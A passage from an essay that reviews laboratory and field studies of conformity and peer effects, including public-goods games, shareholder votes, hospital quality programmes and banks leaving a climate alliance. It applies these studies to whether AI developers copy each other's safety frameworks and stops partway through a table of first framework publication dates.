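Researchers can isolate conformity by showing people the behaviour of a group that can't affect their payoffs. In *Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, Bardsley and Sausgruber did this with 156 people in Amsterdam in January 2002. Each session had two groups of six. Each person had 10 tokens, worth €0.70 apiece, and a token given to a group's project paid half a token to each member of that group. Before deciding how much to give, members of the second group saw what the first group had given, but the first group's contributions did not affect their earnings.

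Bardsley and Sausgruber wanted to compare combinations of contributions that real groups would rarely have produced. So they gave each person 13 situations, only one of which was real. In the other 12, they filled in everyone else's contributions using data from an earlier experiment. Participants knew this but didn't know which situation was real, and only the real one paid, so it made sense to treat each one as if it counted.

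In four of the fictional situations, members of the second group decided last, after seeing the contributions of their five groupmates and of all six people in the first group. On average they gave the following number of tokens out of 10:

| | First group gave little | First group gave a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Own groupmates gave little | 2.45 | 2.77 |
| Own groupmates gave a lot | 3.97 | 4.83 |

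A generous first group raised contributions in the second group by about 0.6 tokens on average, although it didn't affect anyone's pay there. Generous groupmates raised them by about 1.8 tokens. Average contributions differed by 2.38 tokens (4.83 − 2.45) between the two situations where the groups behaved alike, and by 1.20 (3.97 − 2.77) between the two where they behaved differently. If people were only reciprocating, they would have ignored the first group, and these two gaps would have been about the same. Chance would then produce a discrepancy this large about 5% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence of conformity. In Bardsley and Sausgruber's regression, the first group's influence on people who decided last was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant.

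The published version, *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision* (2005), attributes roughly a third of conditional cooperation to conformity, which matches the ratio of 0.6 to 1.8. The true share could be higher. Everyone in the second group had seen the first group's contributions, so groupmates who gave a very different amount from the first group would have seemed to have a good reason. Conformists might then have followed their groupmates more closely than they followed the first group, and the calculation would count the difference as reciprocity.

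In some situations, Bardsley and Sausgruber also told members of the first group that the second group would see what they gave. The researchers expected people to give more when setting an example, but people gave slightly less, about 4.9 tokens compared with 5.2 when nobody in the other group would see. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people do more in front of an audience to earn its respect, at least among strangers who never meet. Bardsley and Sausgruber suggest that people may find it embarrassing to be seen giving a lot when their own groupmates gave little.

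### Following a colleague down but not up

Thöni and Gächter looked for copying in the wage game from the previous section, where two workers share an employer but have separate earnings. Even with separate payoffs, it is hard to tell who influenced whom when people in a group act alike, which is known as the reflection problem. If two workers can watch each other and both slack off, either could have influenced the other, or both could have thought the wage was too low.

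The experiment solved this problem with a revision stage. Both workers first chose an effort, without knowing that the other would see it or that they could change it later. Each then learned the other's choice and could revise their own. A random draw picked one worker whose revision counted, while the other's original choice stood. A worker who revised was therefore reacting to an effort that was already fixed. The colleague couldn't have chosen that effort to set an example, because they hadn't known anyone would see it.

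Workers revised their effort more when they learned what a colleague had done, even though the colleague's choice couldn't affect their earnings. Because people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to their peers, 106 of the 326 workers went through the revision stage without learning their colleague's effort. Of these, 23% revised their own effort, compared with 33% of the 220 who did learn it. The average revision, counting no change as zero, was 0.37 units for workers who didn't see their colleague's effort and 0.97 for those who did.

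Workers reacted mostly to colleagues who had done less, though. For each unit of difference, they cut their own effort by 0.38 units when a colleague had done less, but raised it by only 0.04 units when a colleague had done more, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among workers with a less hard-working colleague, 20 matched the colleague exactly, 18 moved part of the way and 19 didn't move. Among those with a harder-working colleague, 8 matched, 5 moved part of the way and 49 didn't move.

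Some of this asymmetry may arise because workers who chose the minimum effort could only have a colleague who chose the same or more. Many of these workers probably cared only about money and would have ignored any colleague. Thöni and Gächter allow workers at the minimum to have a different average revision, but not a different reaction to their colleague, so these workers could be lowering the estimated reaction to colleagues who chose more effort.

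Social learning is an unlikely explanation, because the workers probably already knew they could make more money by slacking off. All but 11 of the 489 participants, who included the employers, had used an on-screen calculator to work out the payoffs when workers choose the most selfish effort.

Inequality aversion doesn't fit well either. Thöni and Gächter asked some workers to guess their colleague's effort before seeing it, then compared the error in each guess with how much the worker revised their own effort. For each unit by which the colleague's effort exceeded the guess, workers raised their own by 0.26 units on average. Most theories of altruism and inequality aversion predict that workers would lower it by 0.57 to 0.98 units. Fehr and Schmidt's theory allows for workers who match a colleague exactly, but this type accounts for only 14 of the 73 revisions.

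In a similar game run by Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton, the second employee also worked harder when the first one did. Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequality aversion can predict copying with that game's payoffs, but it mostly predicts the opposite in Thöni and Gächter's main version, where effort is worth more to the employer. A simple conformist would copy in both games. The copying that Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton found therefore fits either motive, but the copying in Thöni and Gächter's game is evidence against inequality aversion as the general explanation.

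The two designs also record choices differently. In the game of Gächter and colleagues, the second employee states a response to every effort that the first might choose. This gives a complete response curve, but doesn't show what effort the employee would have chosen without knowing anything about the colleague. If the curve slopes upwards, hard-working colleagues might be raising people's effort above that level, or lazy ones might be lowering it. Thöni and Gächter can tell these apart because each worker in their experiment made an initial choice. The asymmetry could therefore exist in both games, even though only Thöni and Gächter's design can detect it.

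Some studies of real work show the opposite. Thöni and Gächter cite Armin Falk and Andrea Ichino (2006) and Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009), who found that less productive workers did more when they and their peers could see each other. Those workers could talk to each other and were doing a real task, while Thöni and Gächter's subjects made anonymous choices on a screen. AI developers are closer to the workers in this respect, because their staff know each other and can criticise each other publicly.

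### Does the asymmetry hold up?

*Conforming with Peers in Honesty and Cooperation* (Isler and Gächter, 2021) reports two further tests of copying, run online with 815 people. In the first, participants thought of a number from 0 to 9, saw a random number, and could claim 50 cents if the two matched, which nobody could check. Honest people would claim about 4 matches in 40 rounds on average, but participants claimed 10.8. Halfway through, 329 of them learned how many matches a randomly chosen peer had claimed. For every ten extra matches the peer had claimed, they later claimed about one more themselves.

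Nobody in this task could affect a peer's earnings, and there was no employer or group project. The reaction is therefore hard to explain by reciprocity. It is also hard to explain by concern for a third party, unless people cared somewhat about the experimenters' budget. The reaction is also small. A surprisingly dishonest peer had about 1.7 times the effect of a surprisingly honest one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

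The second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could keep a dollar or share it for the benefit of both. Participants stated what they would do if their partner shared the dollar and if their partner kept it. They then saw the answers of a peer who wasn't their partner, and could revise their own. Of the people whose peer was less cooperative than they had expected, 22.7% became less cooperative. Of those whose peer was more cooperative than expected, 10.5% became more cooperative. Isler and Gächter conclude that the negative influence was 2.2 times as large as the positive one.

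This comparison leaves out how people changed without seeing a peer. In the comparison groups, 10.7% became less cooperative and 4.3% became more so, a net drop of about 6 percentage points. People with a disappointing peer had a net drop of about 14 points, after counting those who became more cooperative, so the peer seems to have accounted for only about 7 points. People with a surprisingly cooperative peer had a net rise of about 3 points, more than 9 points better than the comparison groups. Counted this way, good examples had at least as much influence as bad ones. The numbers are small (88 people had a disappointing peer and 95 a surprisingly cooperative one), and people who expect a lot from others may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't establish that people follow good examples more than bad ones. But the evidence that they follow bad examples more depends heavily on Thöni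 and Gächter's experiment.

If the asymmetry does apply to companies, a developer that abandons a safety measure would influence its rivals more than one that adopts it.

### Copying what one can't see

In all the experiments above, participants saw what their peers did or said they would do, which leaves some room for social learning. Goette and Tripodi, in *Social Influence in Prosocial Behavior*, ruled it out by hiding the peer's behaviour. Their 2,914 online participants could raise money for the charity Médecins Sans Frontières by typing the same two letters 100 times for each donation. Each participant had a zero, one-in-six or one-in-three chance of earning a bonus for every donation. Participants knew their peer's chance of a bonus but never saw how much the peer donated. The chances depended on the roll of a die, so participants could not infer from them whether the charity was any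 good.

When the peer's chance of a bonus rose from zero to one in six, participants expected the peer to donate more, and they donated more themselves. Goette and Tripodi detected this effect only among participants who said they felt close to their peer, whom they had met in an online chat while matching paintings to artists. For these participants, raising the peer's chance had half as much effect as raising their own.

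Raising the peer's chance further, to one in three, instead led participants to cut their own donations. They correctly expected the peer to donate no more than before. Goette and Tripodi suggest that people want to match a peer who acts out of generosity, but want this less when the peer seems to be donating for the money.

If this holds for AI developers, they would be less likely to copy a rival's safety measure when it looks like a response to customers or regulators. They could also copy internal practices they can't observe, by guessing from a rival's circumstances what it is probably doing. Both are long extrapolations from people typing for charity, and the result about closeness suggests that copying might be weak between companies whose staff don't identify with each other.

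### How much of it is confusion?

One explanation for conditional cooperation is that many people don't understand the game. Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler (2010) and Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) had people play a public-goods game with computers, so players had no kindness to repay and no one else to help. Yet about half of them gave more when the computers gave more, about the same share as among people playing with people. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

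Someone filling in a table with eleven or more rows, one for each amount that others might give, may assume that the answers are supposed to differ. Psychologists have also found that people's answers can shift towards an irrelevant number, an effect called anchoring.

One reply is that people playing with computers may not have known who, if anyone, would receive the computers' earnings. Some may have thought they were giving money to the experimenters or another participant. A better test uses only human players and changes only where the contributions come from.

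In 2018, 191 students took part in an experiment of this kind in a Prague laboratory. They played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each. Each token a student put into the project paid 0.75 to every member. After choosing a single contribution, each student filled in the same contribution table under four conditions, in random order. The slope in the table below is the number of extra tokens students gave for each one-token increase in the average they were responding to.

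| Where the groupmates' contributions came from | What the student responded to | Motives that could still operate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groupmates' own choices | The groupmates' average | Reciprocity, conformity, inequality aversion, confusion | 0.495 |
| The choices of three people outside the group | The groupmates' average | Conformity, inequality aversion, confusion | 0.492 |
| Random numbers from a computer | The groupmates' average | Inequality aversion, confusion | 0.440 |
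| Random numbers from a computer | The average of unrelated random numbers | Confusion | 0.322 |

Each step down the table removes one motive, so the fall in the slope measures how much that motive contributed, provided the motives' effects are additive. Reciprocity accounts for less than 1% of the total, conformity for about 10%, and inequality aversion for about 24%. The remaining 65% comes from confusion, anchoring and anything else that makes people respond to a meaningless number.

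Students might have carried over a habit from one condition to the next without reading the new instructions. So the experimenters repeated the first and last conditions with new participants, 60 per condition, each of whom saw only one condition. In the revised instructions, they told participants outright that the number in the table was unrelated to their groupmates' contributions, and they also gave them a quiz. The share due to confusion and similar causes fell to 59%, or 45% among participants who answered every quiz question correctly.

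So confusion accounts for much of the conditional cooperation in these games, but probably not all of it. The 24% due to inequality aversion is weak evidence that people copy peers when payoffs are separate, because players who compare themselves only with their peers would then have no reason to copy. The remaining explanation is conformity, which added about 0.05 tokens for each token that others gave, and this effect was only borderline statistically significant. Some of it may have come from people repaying one person's kindness by being kind to another.

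Anchoring could also have inflated Bardsley and Sausgruber's estimate. Their participants saw six numbers from the other group, but the experiment had no control group that saw six randomly generated numbers. Some of the one-third share attributed to conformity might therefore be a reaction to the numbers themselves, regardless of their source.

Thöni and Gächter's result is harder to attribute to anchoring. Anchoring could explain why workers revised their effort more often after seeing a colleague's, since the comparison group saw no number. But an anchor should pull effort up as well as down, and workers barely raised theirs. They seem more likely to have decided that they didn't have to do more than a colleague. Goette and Tripodi's participants never saw a donation figure from their peer, so they had none to anchor on.

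Companies have months to study a safety measure and lawyers to read the rules, so they are less likely than students to misunderstand what it costs them. But a developer with no good way to work out a risk threshold or testing interval might still anchor on the number in a rival's document.

### When a partner and a group set different examples

The Prague experiment found almost no reciprocity, but reciprocity may be stronger in other settings. In a group project, a player can't reward one generous groupmate without also rewarding the others. *Reciprocity Outperforms Conformity to Promote Cooperation* (Romano and Balliet, 2017) used a game with a single partner and tested reciprocity against conformity.

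In their first study, 704 people online did an exercise meant to make them feel part of a group of six. Each then had 100 lottery tickets and could give any number of them to a new partner, who would receive double. First, though, they saw how the partner had supposedly treated each of their five groupmates, and how the groupmates had treated the partner. The experimenters had set these choices in advance, so that the partner and the group were each either generous or stingy. On average, people gave the partner this many tickets:

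| | Partner had been stingy | Partner had been generous |
|---|---|---|
| Group had been stingy | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Group had been generous | 13.4 | 69.8 |

When the two examples conflicted, people gave 34.6 tickets to a generous partner whom their group had treated badly, but only 13.4 to a stingy partner whom their group had treated well, so reciprocity had more influence than the group's example in these cases. The group's example still mattered when the partner was generous, since people gave 69.8 tickets if their group had also been generous, twice the 34.6 they gave otherwise. When the partner was stingy, people gave less if their group had been generous, perhaps because they had just watched the partner take advantage of five people in a row.

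This comparison doesn't show what people would do if their payoffs were independent, since they would then have nothing to reciprocate. The results suggest that conformity is easy to override, and the stakes were tiny, since all 100 tickets together had a 1% chance of winning $2. Romano and Balliet also found that some of the conformity came from people's concern for their own reputation, which would make it less purely a preference for acting like others.

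### How much the price matters

If people had a fixed disposition to copy, they would copy however much they gave up by doing so, within reason. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, tested this with 138 online workers and 152 students, who played eight versions of a two-person game. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second then responds. If both cooperate, each gets 500 points. If the first cooperates and the second defects, the second gets 600 or 800 points, depending on the version, and the first gets between 20 and 180.

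The share of online workers who cooperated only if the first player did ranged from 27% to 48% across the eight versions of the game, and the range among students was almost the same. More than 70% of people in each group changed their strategy at least once. People were more likely to reciprocate cooperation when defecting would gain them little, and when it would greatly reduce the other player's payoff.

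Selfish people who make random mistakes could produce the same pattern, because they would make fewer mistakes when mistakes lose them more money. So Baader and colleagues ran a second experiment with up to 64 versions of the game per person, enough to estimate each person's preferences separately from their error rate. About two-thirds of the second players put a clearly positive weight on the other player's earnings. Another 12% always took the most money for themselves when the first player cooperated, and 6% always cooperated in return. These results are also some evidence against the view that conditional cooperation is only confusion.

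People returned cooperation more often when defecting would hurt the other player more. Under payoff independence, a developer that doesn't copy its rival doesn't hurt the rival, so this finding suggests that copying would be less likely. The effect of price also suggests that companies would copy cheap measures, such as publishing a document, more readily than expensive ones, such as delaying a release. Companies that copy for strategic reasons would do the same, so this pattern wouldn't help to tell the motives apart.

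### A race between AI developers in the laboratory

None of these experiments mentioned AI. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) told participants they were developing a technology in competition with another person. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

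Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which mattered only if the player won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds the player had spent on unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypotheses that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Unsafe choices were about equally common at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and people who avoided risk in a separate task weren't noticeably safer in the race.

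The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent choosing unsafely in the previous round. In the two fullest models, this raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 80 to 90%, with the models' other terms at their baseline values. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafely more often than players who were ahead, although the statistical evidence for this depended on the model. A player's own previous choice mattered little once the models included the opponent's behaviour and the state of the race.

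This result was exploratory and needs a preregistered replication, because researchers who look for many patterns after their main hypotheses fail will sometimes find one by luck. The small p-values (0.001 and 0.002) and the similar results across models make luck less likely.

Even if the result replicates, the race can't show whether people would copy without a strategic reason, because the players' payoffs were linked. An opponent who has just been unsafe is half a step further along than a safe one would be and may well be unsafe again, so a player who stays safe risks losing the race. Fernández Domingos and Han control for the current distance between the players, which removes the effect of being behind but not of expecting to fall behind. A selfish player, a conformist and someone annoyed by the opponent's recklessness could all respond to an unsafe choice in the same way.

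A control treatment could test whether players still copy each other when falling behind doesn't reduce their earnings. It would keep the AI story, the risks and the display of the other player's choices, but put each player in a separate race. Players would earn money each round based only on their own choice, and would win a prize for their own progress regardless of the other player's. The experimenters would also have to state the risks exactly, because players who were unsure about them might copy the other player in the belief that that player knew more.

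Each participant could watch the recorded choices of an earlier player, since two live players would influence each other and bring back the reflection problem. A random draw would decide whether that earlier player was mostly safe or mostly unsafe. A second group would watch choices that they knew a computer had made at random, to measure anchoring and confusion, and a third group would see no choices at all. If participants reacted more to the recorded person than to the computer, that would be a peer effect. If they reacted equally little to both, strategy or reciprocity would be the likelier explanation for the original result. Comparisons with the third group would show whether a safe peer increases participants' safe choices as much as an unsafe peer reduces them.

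## Do firms in other industries copy voluntary measures without a competitive reason?

The laboratory subjects were individuals. A company can't feel awkward about differing from its rivals, so conformity could affect which safety measures it adopts only through the people who run and advise it.

Founders and chief executives compare themselves with a small set of counterparts. *Follow the leader (or not)* argues that companies are more likely to imitate peers with charismatic chief executives and less likely to imitate peers with narcissistic ones. Directors often sit on several boards and carry practices from one to the next. Safety staff also change employers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left for Anthropic in 2024. Advisers such as METR work with several developers at once.

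Some of these routes make companies similar without copying. If a researcher persuades her new employer to run a test she designed at her old one, both companies run it because of her. The new employer might have adopted it even if the old one had since dropped it.

Managers can also have a selfish reason to copy when their company has none. Suppose a precaution reduces a manager's bonus by 0.2 and does not affect the 5% chance of an accident. After an accident, the manager loses 4 if the company's precautions matched industry practice and 10 if they fell short. Once the company's peers have adopted the precaution, the manager loses 0.5 on average by holding back and 0.4 by adopting, so the manager adopts. If the peers hadn't adopted it, the manager would lose only 0.2 on average by holding back. To an outsider, the adoption would look like pure conformity, since the company's payoff need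 not depend on its peers.

### Why organisations become alike

Sociologists usually start from DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983), which describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more similar. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments and large customers. Imitative pressure arises when managers don't know what to do and copy an organisation that seems successful. Professional pressure comes from shared training and networks, through which managers in different organisations learn to regard the same practices as proper.

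Coercive, professional and imitative pressure can all make organisations alike, but only imitative pressure has to involve copying. Coercive pressure changes an organisation's payoffs, so the organisation may give in out of self-interest. Professional pressure can make organisations alike even if none of them watches the others. Imitative pressure grows with uncertainty, so much of the copying could be social learning.

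An anecdote about the theory's origin has the same ambiguity. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see brightly dressed students rush into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. The students ended up looking the same, but each had a good reason to change clothes regardless of what the others wore, because recruiters were about to judge them.

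*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation by motive. In information-based theories, firms copy others they think are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, firms copy competitors to keep up with them or to limit competition.

These motives should produce different patterns of copying. A firm looking for information should follow whoever seems best informed, including firms in other markets, and should copy less as it gains experience of its own. A firm worried about rivals should follow those that compete for its customers, even if it thinks they know no more than it does. But close competitors also face the most similar problems, which makes their choices the most informative. So copying that increases with competition suggests rivalry but doesn't prove it. Copying between firms that don't compete is easier to interpret, because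 the remaining explanations are mostly information, conformity and common causes.

### Narrow shareholder votes

The best evidence on whether companies influence each other comes from *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility* (Cao, Liang and Zhan, 2019), a study of US shareholder votes on proposals asking companies to do more on matters such as the environment, workforce diversity and employee relations. In May 2010, for example, 51.2% of votes at the power company IDACORP backed a proposal to cut greenhouse-gas emissions, while a proposal on carbon dioxide at the coal company Massey Energy got 45.6% and failed.

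Whether a proposal narrowly passes or fails is largely luck, and that luck is unrelated to the company's competitors. So if competitors of companies where proposals narrowly passed later take more voluntary measures than competitors of companies where they narrowly failed, the vote probably caused the difference. This comparison deals with both the reflection problem and common causes, since a new law or a change in public opinion would affect both groups of competitors.

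An earlier draft by Cao and colleagues covers more than 3,000 companies from 1997 to 2011. They identified competitors by comparing how companies described their products in annual reports. Their social responsibility score could range from −4 to +4, but most companies were close to the average of −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.42. In the year after a vote, competitors of a company where a proposal had narrowly passed scored 0.16 (almost two-fifths of a standard deviation) higher than competitors of a company where one had narrowly failed.

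The competitors also copied the type of measure. After votes on environmental proposals, only their environmental scores rose significantly. They mostly added good deeds, such as new programmes, and the harms that the score also counts did not fall significantly. So they might have been copying what was easiest to show.

The sample has 38,630 pairings of a vote with a competing company, but the main estimate uses only 135 different votes, and "narrow" here includes results up to about 16 percentage points from 50% support. Cao and colleagues adjust for how scores change as support rises, and their result holds when they halve this range.

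Two results suggest that companies reacted because of rivalry. The effect appeared mainly where the voting company faced strong competition, and companies of similar size, valuation and debt that didn't compete with it showed no significant reaction. If managers simply liked to copy other companies, these non-competitors should have reacted at least a little, unless managers only care about matching companies in their own market. However, the competition measure describes the voting company's whole market and doesn't measure how directly it competes with any one peer.

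Two other results fit a purely competitive motive less well. First, competitors' scores rose by about 0.10 even when the company ignored the non-binding vote, compared with 0.17 when it carried out the proposal. Competitors may have expected the company to act eventually, or the vote may have persuaded them that shareholders now wanted such measures. Second, companies in a strategic alliance with the voting company, such as a joint venture, reacted almost twice as strongly as competitors did. However, alliance partners share projects and can gain from each other's success, so their payoffs aren't independent.

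The stock market's reaction can support either reading. Over the three days around a vote, competitors' share prices did 0.58% worse if the proposal narrowly passed than if it narrowly failed, while alliance partners' did 1.17% better. In the draft, Cao and colleagues took the loss as a sign that competitors copy without working out whether it pays, which they called "keeping up with the Joneses". In the published version, they instead call the copying a strategic response to a competitive threat, because the losses were larger for companies that would have more trouble catching up.

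The published reading seems more plausible given the results on competition, but share prices can't confirm it. Investors price a competitor's shares before it has copied anything, so a fall reflects both the damage from the other company's new programme and the expected cost of copying it. Companies that struggle to catch up might lose more because they can't win back customers, or because copying costs them more.

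### Copying between firms that don't compete

US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving on the boards of two competing companies. Measures that spread through shared directors therefore spread mostly between companies that don't compete.

The sociologists Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve used this kind of link in *Corporate Elite Networks and Governance Changes in the 1980s* (1997) to study two ways large US companies responded to a wave of hostile takeovers. A "poison pill" makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting shareholders other than the acquirer buy new shares at a discount. A "golden parachute" promises executives a large payment if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Poison pills spread quickly through shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly among companies near each other.

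The takeover wave gave all these companies a reason to defend themselves, but it doesn't explain why poison pills spread between companies that shared directors. Strategy doesn't explain this pattern well either. A raider deterred by one company's pill might have gone after an unprotected company instead, but had no particular reason to choose one that shared a director with the first. The remaining explanations are information and conformity, and both can work through a shared director. A director who has already sat through the lawyers' presentation on poison pills knows how they work and that respectable boards use them.

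Evidence from hospitals can help distinguish these two motives, because the version of a practice that an organisation adopts can reveal something about its reasons. Most US hospitals don't compete with hospitals in distant cities, but they belong to national networks. *Customization or conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) studied how more than 2,700 US hospitals took up total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance. It measured how closely each hospital's version matched the standard pattern among adopters.

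Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own needs and gained efficiency, while late adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy, meaning that outsiders saw them as properly run. Adopters that followed the standard more closely tended to gain more legitimacy and less efficiency.

Among hospitals that adopted quality management early, those with more alliance partners already using it conformed less to the standard version, perhaps because the partners advised them on what to change. Among late adopters, those with more such partners conformed more. So the number of partners that have adopted a practice doesn't show whether an organisation is learning from them or merely conforming.

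Even the late adopters may have conformed out of self-interest. Hospitals benefit from legitimacy because they depend on insurers, donors and accreditors. In the early 1990s, the main US accrediting body was building continuous quality improvement into its standards, which gave late adopters a reason to choose the version that inspectors would recognise. This is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense.

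### When one firm's accident hurts them all

Firms in a dangerous industry have another reason to care what their peers do. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged trust in chemical companies everywhere. The US chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the programme was a response to the public's negative view of the industry. In a chapter on such programmes, Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

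Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett describe an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that every firm benefits from and any firm can damage. Outsiders can't easily tell careful firms from careless ones, so they blame the whole industry when one firm has an accident. A firm that signs up to its peers' safety code may therefore look like it is conforming when it is protecting the reputation it shares with them.

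Whether this gives a firm a reason to copy its peers depends on how their precautions combine, as with the shared harms discussed earlier. Suppose an industry has twelve firms, and each careless firm has a 10% chance of an accident while careful firms have none. If every accident costs every firm 100, being careful saves a firm 10 on average, whatever the others do. This is the shared-benefit case from earlier, in which a firm has no self-interested reason to copy its peers.

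Suppose instead that the industry can lose its reputation only once, so that further accidents do no extra damage. If $k$ of the other firms are careless, a firm's own care matters only when none of them has an accident, which happens with probability $0.9^k$. Being careful is then worth

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^k$$

The benefit to a firm of being careful is about 3.1 when all eleven other firms are careless and 10 when none are. If being careful costs 5, a selfish firm should do it only when six or fewer of the others are careless. Each firm that becomes careful increases the benefit for the rest, so a wave of adoption driven entirely by self-interest would look just like conformity.

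A firm protecting a shared reputation in this way would need its peers to act carefully, because their signatures alone wouldn't help. Responsible Care did badly on this count. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective-action problems in the programme. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), later found that members didn't reduce pollution faster than other chemical firms, and if anything improved more slowly. They conclude that opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

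Firms weren't assigned to the programme at random, so the comparison can't show exactly what membership did. The industry was also getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, a defender of Responsible Care replied that the association had since replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

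Responsible Care is also weak evidence that firms copy each other's decisions. The trade association made the programme a condition of membership, so all members had to sign the same commitments. A company could still have stayed out, since, as Nash points out, firms can enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. The programme does show that a whole group of firms can adopt the same public commitment while their conduct improves no faster than that of firms outside the group.

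### Banks leaving a climate alliance

Firms can also leave a commitment one after another. Banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed within four weeks, and JPMorgan, the last of the six largest US banks, left on 7 January 2025. The big Canadian banks left later that month, several Japanese banks in the spring, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the summer. The alliance had loosened its rules in April, but banks kept leaving, and it closed in October.

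The banks had other reasons to leave, although their departures look like copying. Republican state attorneys general had been investigating the large US banks' membership since 2022. Texas was reviewing whether members were breaking a state law against boycotting energy companies, and they could have lost business with the state as a result. In November 2024, Donald Trump won the presidential election, and Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, claiming that their joint climate commitments broke antitrust law. Goldman left less than two weeks after that lawsuit. All six banks faced the same threat, and each might have left even if the others had stayed.

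One bank's departure could also have changed the payoffs of the rest. Suppose political scrutiny does 12 units of harm in total, split equally among the remaining US members, and membership is worth 2.2 units to each. With six members, each bears 2 units of harm and stays. If one leaves for its own reasons, the other five bear 2.4 each and would be better off leaving too. Competition for customers adds to the incentive to leave, since a bank that refuses to lend to an oil company can lose the client to a bank that has dropped its climate target.

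Goldman's exit also let other banks see how customers and activists reacted before they decided whether to leave, and this may have influenced their choice.

The order of departures fits the political explanation fairly well. The US banks were the most exposed to US politics and left first, while the large European banks stayed for months longer. But the banks that left later also had more departures to copy, so we can't use the order to separate the effects of politics and copying. A better test would compare banks that faced equal legal risk but differed in how closely their executives were connected to Goldman's. Several banks also said they would keep their own climate targets after leaving, so if they copied anything, it may have been only the decision to give up public membership in the alliance.

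### How much carries over to AI developers

These studies make it likely that companies influence each other's voluntary measures. But the study with the strongest design found the effect mainly where competition was strong. The clearest case of copying without competition, the spread of poison pills, could be explained by companies learning from each other. None of the studies isolates companies that copy simply because they prefer to be like their peers.

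This research would be hard to repeat on AI developers because there are few of them. With the scores that Cao and colleagues used, the difference between two groups of six companies would have a standard error of about 0.24, larger than the effect of 0.16 that they found. There are also few narrow votes to study, because founders hold enough voting shares at Alphabet and Meta to decide most shareholder proposals themselves, and the public can't buy shares in some of the other leading developers.

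Firms in a small group that watch each other closely also behave differently from firms in an industry of thousands. A hospital that adopts a new management method probably doesn't expect hospitals across the country to notice, but an AI developer knows that its rivals will read its safety framework the day it comes out. The first developer to publish may therefore do so partly to influence its rivals, which is a strategic reason even if those that follow have none. Close observation also makes it easier to retaliate against a rival that drops a measure, which helps sustain a self-interested arrangement that looks like mutual imitation.

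The uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell link to imitation is probably greater in AI. A chemical company can measure how much it pollutes, but an AI developer has no good way to measure how much a safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe. That leaves more room for developers to learn from each other. The hospital results are a reason to check how closely later frameworks follow earlier ones, and whether developers adapted them to their own models and customers. If a later framework kept a rival's provisions even where they didn't fit the developer's own products, that would be a sign of conformity, or of a wish to satisfy outsiders who expect the standard form.

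Comparing developers that compete less directly could also help show whether competition explains the copying. Nvidia sells chips to many of the other developers, and the South Korean company Naver mostly serves its home market, so both have less reason than OpenAI to worry about losing customers to Anthropic. If companies like these matched Anthropic's measures as readily as OpenAI did, competition for customers would be a less convincing explanation. The comparison would only work for measures that the companies hadn't already promised to governments and that no shared customer or supplier required.

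## Which AI developers adopted safety frameworks, and when?

Naver and Nvidia both promised governments a safety framework before publishing one, so they aren't clean tests of copying without competition. Naver published its framework 27 days after making the promise. Nvidia's framework is dated ten days after the UK government listed the company as having made the promise. To find developers that published without first making such a promise, we have to compare each one's publication and signing dates.

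### Twelve frameworks in seventeen months

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. The table gives each developer's first version. "Signed" refers to the Seoul commitments, the 2024 promise to governments. The last column is a rough judgement based on the models each company had released when it published its framework, because no single measure ranks all twelve at that point.

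| Developer | First framework | Date | Seoul commitments | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Signed eight months later | Among the leaders |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta) | 18 December 2023 | Signed five months later | Among the leaders |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Signed four days later | Among the leaders |
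| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | Already signed | Far behind |
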